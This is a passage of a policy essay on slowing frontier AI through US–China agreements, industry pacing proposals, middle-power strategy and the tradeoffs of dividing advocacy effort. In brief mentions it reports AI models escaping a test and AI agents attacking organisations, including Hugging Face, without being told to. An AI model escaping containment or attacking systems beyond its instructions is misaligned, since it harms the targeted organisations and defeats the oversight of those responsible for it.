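The two great powers would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and each would use its own intelligence agencies to check on the other. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a deal between two countries that others would join later. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did, which is why the other countries matter. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and might face sanctions. If they still tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt their projects.

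That last step resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It would work best against a small country, because using it against the United States or China would risk war.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would end the American lead, give up some useful AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments new powers over researchers, though they think the alternative is worse. If a company managed to control superintelligence, they argue, one to ten people might hold that power. Members would keep their chips under the plan, so a country that quit could quickly start training again.

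An American government that prioritizes its power relative to China would reject all this. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding stricter limits as political support grows.

### Whether China would keep a treaty

In its plan *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. The plan relies on national regulators who are independent of politicians. A critic compared it with how China is governed and found four ways it could fail there.

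Chinese regulators depend on the Communist Party, which may tell them to overlook a violation. Local officials may also protect a company that brings their region growth and prestige. When the central government tried to reduce air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Companies might also evade the limits by training several smaller models and merging them. China has more reason to keep a treaty while it needs foreign chips than it will once it can make its own. The United States is already in that stronger position, and the critic thinks the United States may currently be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than China.

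China's civil nuclear regulators are not independent of the Party either, but they are competent and work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. A treaty on AI could likewise require competence and outside checks instead of independence. MIRI's draft already depends less on national regulators than ControlAI's plan does, because it lets the two powers check on each other. Foreign intelligence agencies would find a large hidden data centre more easily than a few small models that a company planned to merge.

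The pollution campaign also suggests that local evasion matters less when the leadership is determined. In *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, Hanania writes that the Chinese state readily uses force to suppress whatever it considers harmful, even video games that offend public morals, and wonders why it has not tried to slow AI research. If Xi came to fear loss of control, he could probably stop Chinese companies faster than an American president could stop American ones. So the critic's objections add to the case for trying to influence what leaders believe before working on the details of a treaty.

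### The July letter

A more modest request won wide support inside the AI companies. In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked another company, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

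The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

Despite that headline, the employees asked only for the ability to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi thinks this is one reason so many signed, since people could agree to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing on when to start one. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

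Opponents ignored the distinction too. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a hostile commentary, called the proposal "unilateral technological disarmament" because nobody could check whether China was complying. But the employees had asked for help developing ways to check.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for an actual slowdown. Amodei proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

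1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

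Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, the third step has four levels, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level would set a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War agreement on missiles. The article objects that satellites could count missiles but cannot measure self-improvement. MIRI's limits on chips and training runs are easier to measure but would also stop much more.

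The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media saw the plan as an attempt to keep China behind.

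Some critics doubted that the industry should set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies, in a summary of his argument, that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties.

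Others thought Amodei was asking for too little. Amadori, of ControlAI, had objected to an earlier Amodei essay, arguing that people will survive superintelligence only if the world restricts the development of powerful AI, not its deployment. In November Amodei asked for a law with independent audits and speed limits on self-improvement, but he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

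The first reason does not apply to a pause that China joins. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore asks Amodei whether he would want a pause that included everyone, and suspects he would not. If thezvi is right, Amodei and MIRI disagree mainly about how hard superintelligence is to control, and better relations with China would not settle that.

The same critique reports that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect intellectual property. If American companies hesitate to show everything to evaluators they invited, they will resist Chinese inspectors far more.

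### What the incidents changed

This summer, AI agents attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents were a test of whether a shock can change what leaders expect, and they did change minds in the industry. Amodei gives the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. In the week of the July letter, Altman said companies might have to pace development so that society could prepare. Companies also paused some of their work.

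josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites an Associated Press-NORC poll from early October in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. The poll is weak evidence of support for a treaty, because people who dislike the pace of AI may still oppose slowing down if they think China won't.

Governments did less. After the incidents, Trump accepted a voluntary accord with AI companies and a channel with China for discussing incidents, neither of which shortens the American lead. In September Hanania thought it would be surprising if no slowdown followed, but two months later Amodei was still asking for a law.

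In August, Leicht's *Locked Down* described American officials who were considering whether to restrict open models, limit the most capable models to trusted partners, and give intelligence agencies more say over AI policy. Leicht expects the state to take control of frontier AI much as it took control of tanks and missiles. State control could keep dangerous models away from criminals without slowing the models' development, but it could also concentrate power in a few officials.

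So far, the incidents have mostly made possible measures that governments could accept while still competing. This supports the premise that advocates cannot do much about the rivalry, at least in the short run. But that premise concerns the rivalry, and people can come to fear a race without liking their rivals any better. The July signatories asked for a slowdown, and some of them run the projects it would affect.

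It is hard to tell how much of the change was due to advocates. AI agents frightened the industry more in one summer than years of warnings had. But advocates had prepared some of what followed. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the July letter, and Amodei could propose outside evaluators partly because METR already existed. Advocates who wait for a crisis before working out a proposal will probably be too late to influence the response.

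### Whether planning for rivalry makes it worse

Amodei's plan is also useful evidence on whether planning for competition intensifies it. He asks the United States to slow down while keeping chips from China and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. The New Indian Express counts three paragraphs on chips in his essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

The article compares this with the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state that is behind may speed up while the leader pauses. According to the article, the trailing state stops speeding up when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, export controls can reduce what the United States would lose by slowing down, but they do nothing to convince Chinese leaders that the danger is real. They may even make the warning less believable, since the people giving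 it are also trying to keep China behind.

An advocate who avoids talk of competition with China will still face the China argument in Washington. The July signatories proposed no measures against China, and Dossier still accused them of helping it. Avoiding the subject may help her in Beijing, where officials have one less reason to dismiss her, but nobody has shown that such restraint changed Chinese policy.

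### What middle powers can do

The same disagreement divides advocates outside the two great powers. Leicht thinks advocates in middle powers should give up trying to steer frontier development. He points out that the European Union has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and believes American companies could ask their government for help if the rules became a real burden. He suspects most of the officials who matter have never heard of the campaign for "red lines" at the United Nations.

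Leicht also thinks these efforts do harm. American advocates now have to deny that they want to import European regulation, and advocates in middle powers lose influence when they ask a country to spend its limited bargaining power on a global cause. He wants them to work on problems their own governments can address:

- **Misuse.** Criminals and terrorists will target rich countries whose governments are unprepared. A country that cannot regulate American models has more reason to pay for defences against them.
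- **Lost income.** If AI replaces workers, their wages may turn into revenue for American companies, which other governments cannot easily tax and redistribute.
- **War.** Countries that gain or lose power suddenly because of AI may start conflicts that upset relations between the United States and China.

Other advocates want middle powers to act together. Leicht describes a paper by ControlAI and Conjecture, another AI safety organisation, in which a coalition would press for limits on superintelligence and threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure, even an ally's. The case for such a coalition is that its members have no say in the decision but would suffer as badly from loss of control as the United States or China. Some also have leverage, such as the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

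Leicht admires the paper's honesty about what coercing the United States would take, but thinks the plan is impossible. He argues that each member could gain a great deal by making its own deal with Washington, and that there would be no easy way to back down. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain could interrupt AI development, but thinks that doing so would ruin their own economies and that they would try it only in desperation.

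He is convincing about coercion, but his argument is weaker against quieter forms of influence. Britain helped test Kimi K3 with the American government's centre without having to threaten anyone. Middle powers could also help develop inspection methods that neither great power would trust the other to design. And if MIRI is right that companies elsewhere would catch up within a few years of a joint halt, the two great powers would need these countries' cooperation.

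### Which strategy suits which future

Some AI governance researchers have compared three broad strategies. In cooperative development, governments regulate AI, work together and favour trustworthy developers. In strategic advantage, the United States and its allies take over or direct the leading projects and try to get well ahead. A global moratorium stops frontier development. Which strategy the researchers prefer depends on how hard it is to align AI with human aims and how soon AI can do any job that a person can do remotely.

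| | Less than 5 years away | 5 to 20 years away | More than 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alignment is easy** | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if AI is extremely close | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| **Alignment is moderately hard** | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Stricter forms of cooperative development, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
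| **Alignment is very hard** | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development, in the hope of a breakthrough |

Having more time favours cooperation because regulation and diplomacy are slow. A moratorium looks better if alignment is very hard because, as Karnofsky noted, winning the race may then be worthless. The researchers think cooperative development is the easiest strategy to switch away from, whereas a country that has spent years seeking dominance will struggle to persuade its rivals that it now wants a treaty. An advocate who is unsure how much time there is and how hard alignment will be therefore has a reason to begin with cooperation.

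The table assumes that all three strategies are possible. The researchers considered a moratorium the least likely, and even a strategy that suits the situation perfectly is useless if no government will adopt it. Advocates also have to consider how likely each effort is to succeed and how it would affect the others.

### Dividing effort

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign for an international halt has a 3 percent chance of success, and that success would cut the risk of catastrophe by 30 percentage points. The campaign would then reduce the risk by 0.9 points on average. A campaign to protect American AI models from theft has a 40 percent chance of success and would cut the risk by 2 points if it succeeded, for an average reduction of 0.8 points. Now suppose that the security campaigners present their measure as a way to beat China, and that this lowers the chance of a halt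 to 2 percent.

| What advocates do | Value of the halt campaign | Value of the security campaign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the halt** | 0.9 | | 0.9 |
| **Only security** | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Both, without interference** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| **Both, with interference** | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Interference reduces the security campaign's benefit from 0.8 points to 0.5, so the campaign is still worth running. With these numbers, it would do more harm than good only if it reduced the chance of a halt from 3 percent to less than about 0.3 percent. But if the chance of a halt had started at 10 percent and the campaign again removed a third of it, the loss would be 1 point, which is more than the 0.8 points the campaign adds. Advocates should therefore worry more about interference as a halt becomes more likely, for instance after a serious accident.

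A campaign for a halt can also hurt the security campaign. Leicht complains that campaigns for global control make officials distrust advocates who offer practical help. If a campaign for a halt lowered the security campaign's chance of success from 40 to 25 percent, the loss would again be 0.3 points.

Advocates rarely have enough money and people for everything. Suppose they can fund only one of the two campaigns in full, and that splitting the budget gives a halt a 2 percent chance and the security measure a 25 percent chance. The split is then worth 1.1 points, more than putting everything into either campaign. But a campaign at half strength may be too small for anyone to notice. If that lowered the halt's chance to 0.5 percent, the split would be worth only 0.65 points, and choosing one campaign would be better.

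Nobody knows the real numbers, but dividing effort works best when the same project helps both strategies. A chip registry helps catch smugglers today and could help verify a treaty later. The early stages of MIRI's plan consist of transparency measures that a government might adopt even if it didn't want a halt. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists the ability to measure risk and the ability to restrain development among the requirements for making advanced AI safe. With good risk measurements, a competing government could recognize when its own models are dangerous, and two cooperating governments would know when to stop.

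It also helps if different organisations do the two kinds of work. Leicht wants many groups in middle powers to change course, but he thinks it is probably good for some to keep campaigning for global limits, so that newer groups can openly disagree with them. An official can then work with a group that wants better security without suspecting it of planning a treaty. This is honest only if the groups really disagree. Officials who discover that one funder quietly runs both will have good reason to distrust both.

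The two strategies undermine each other most when one advocate argues for both to the same audience. An advocate who has told senators that America must reach superintelligence before China cannot easily ask them later to agree that nobody should build it. Some technical choices also bring the strategies into conflict. If the government moves frontier research into secret facilities to protect it from spies, letting Chinese inspectors in later will be much harder, and Chinese leaders will have less reason to believe any American promise to stop.
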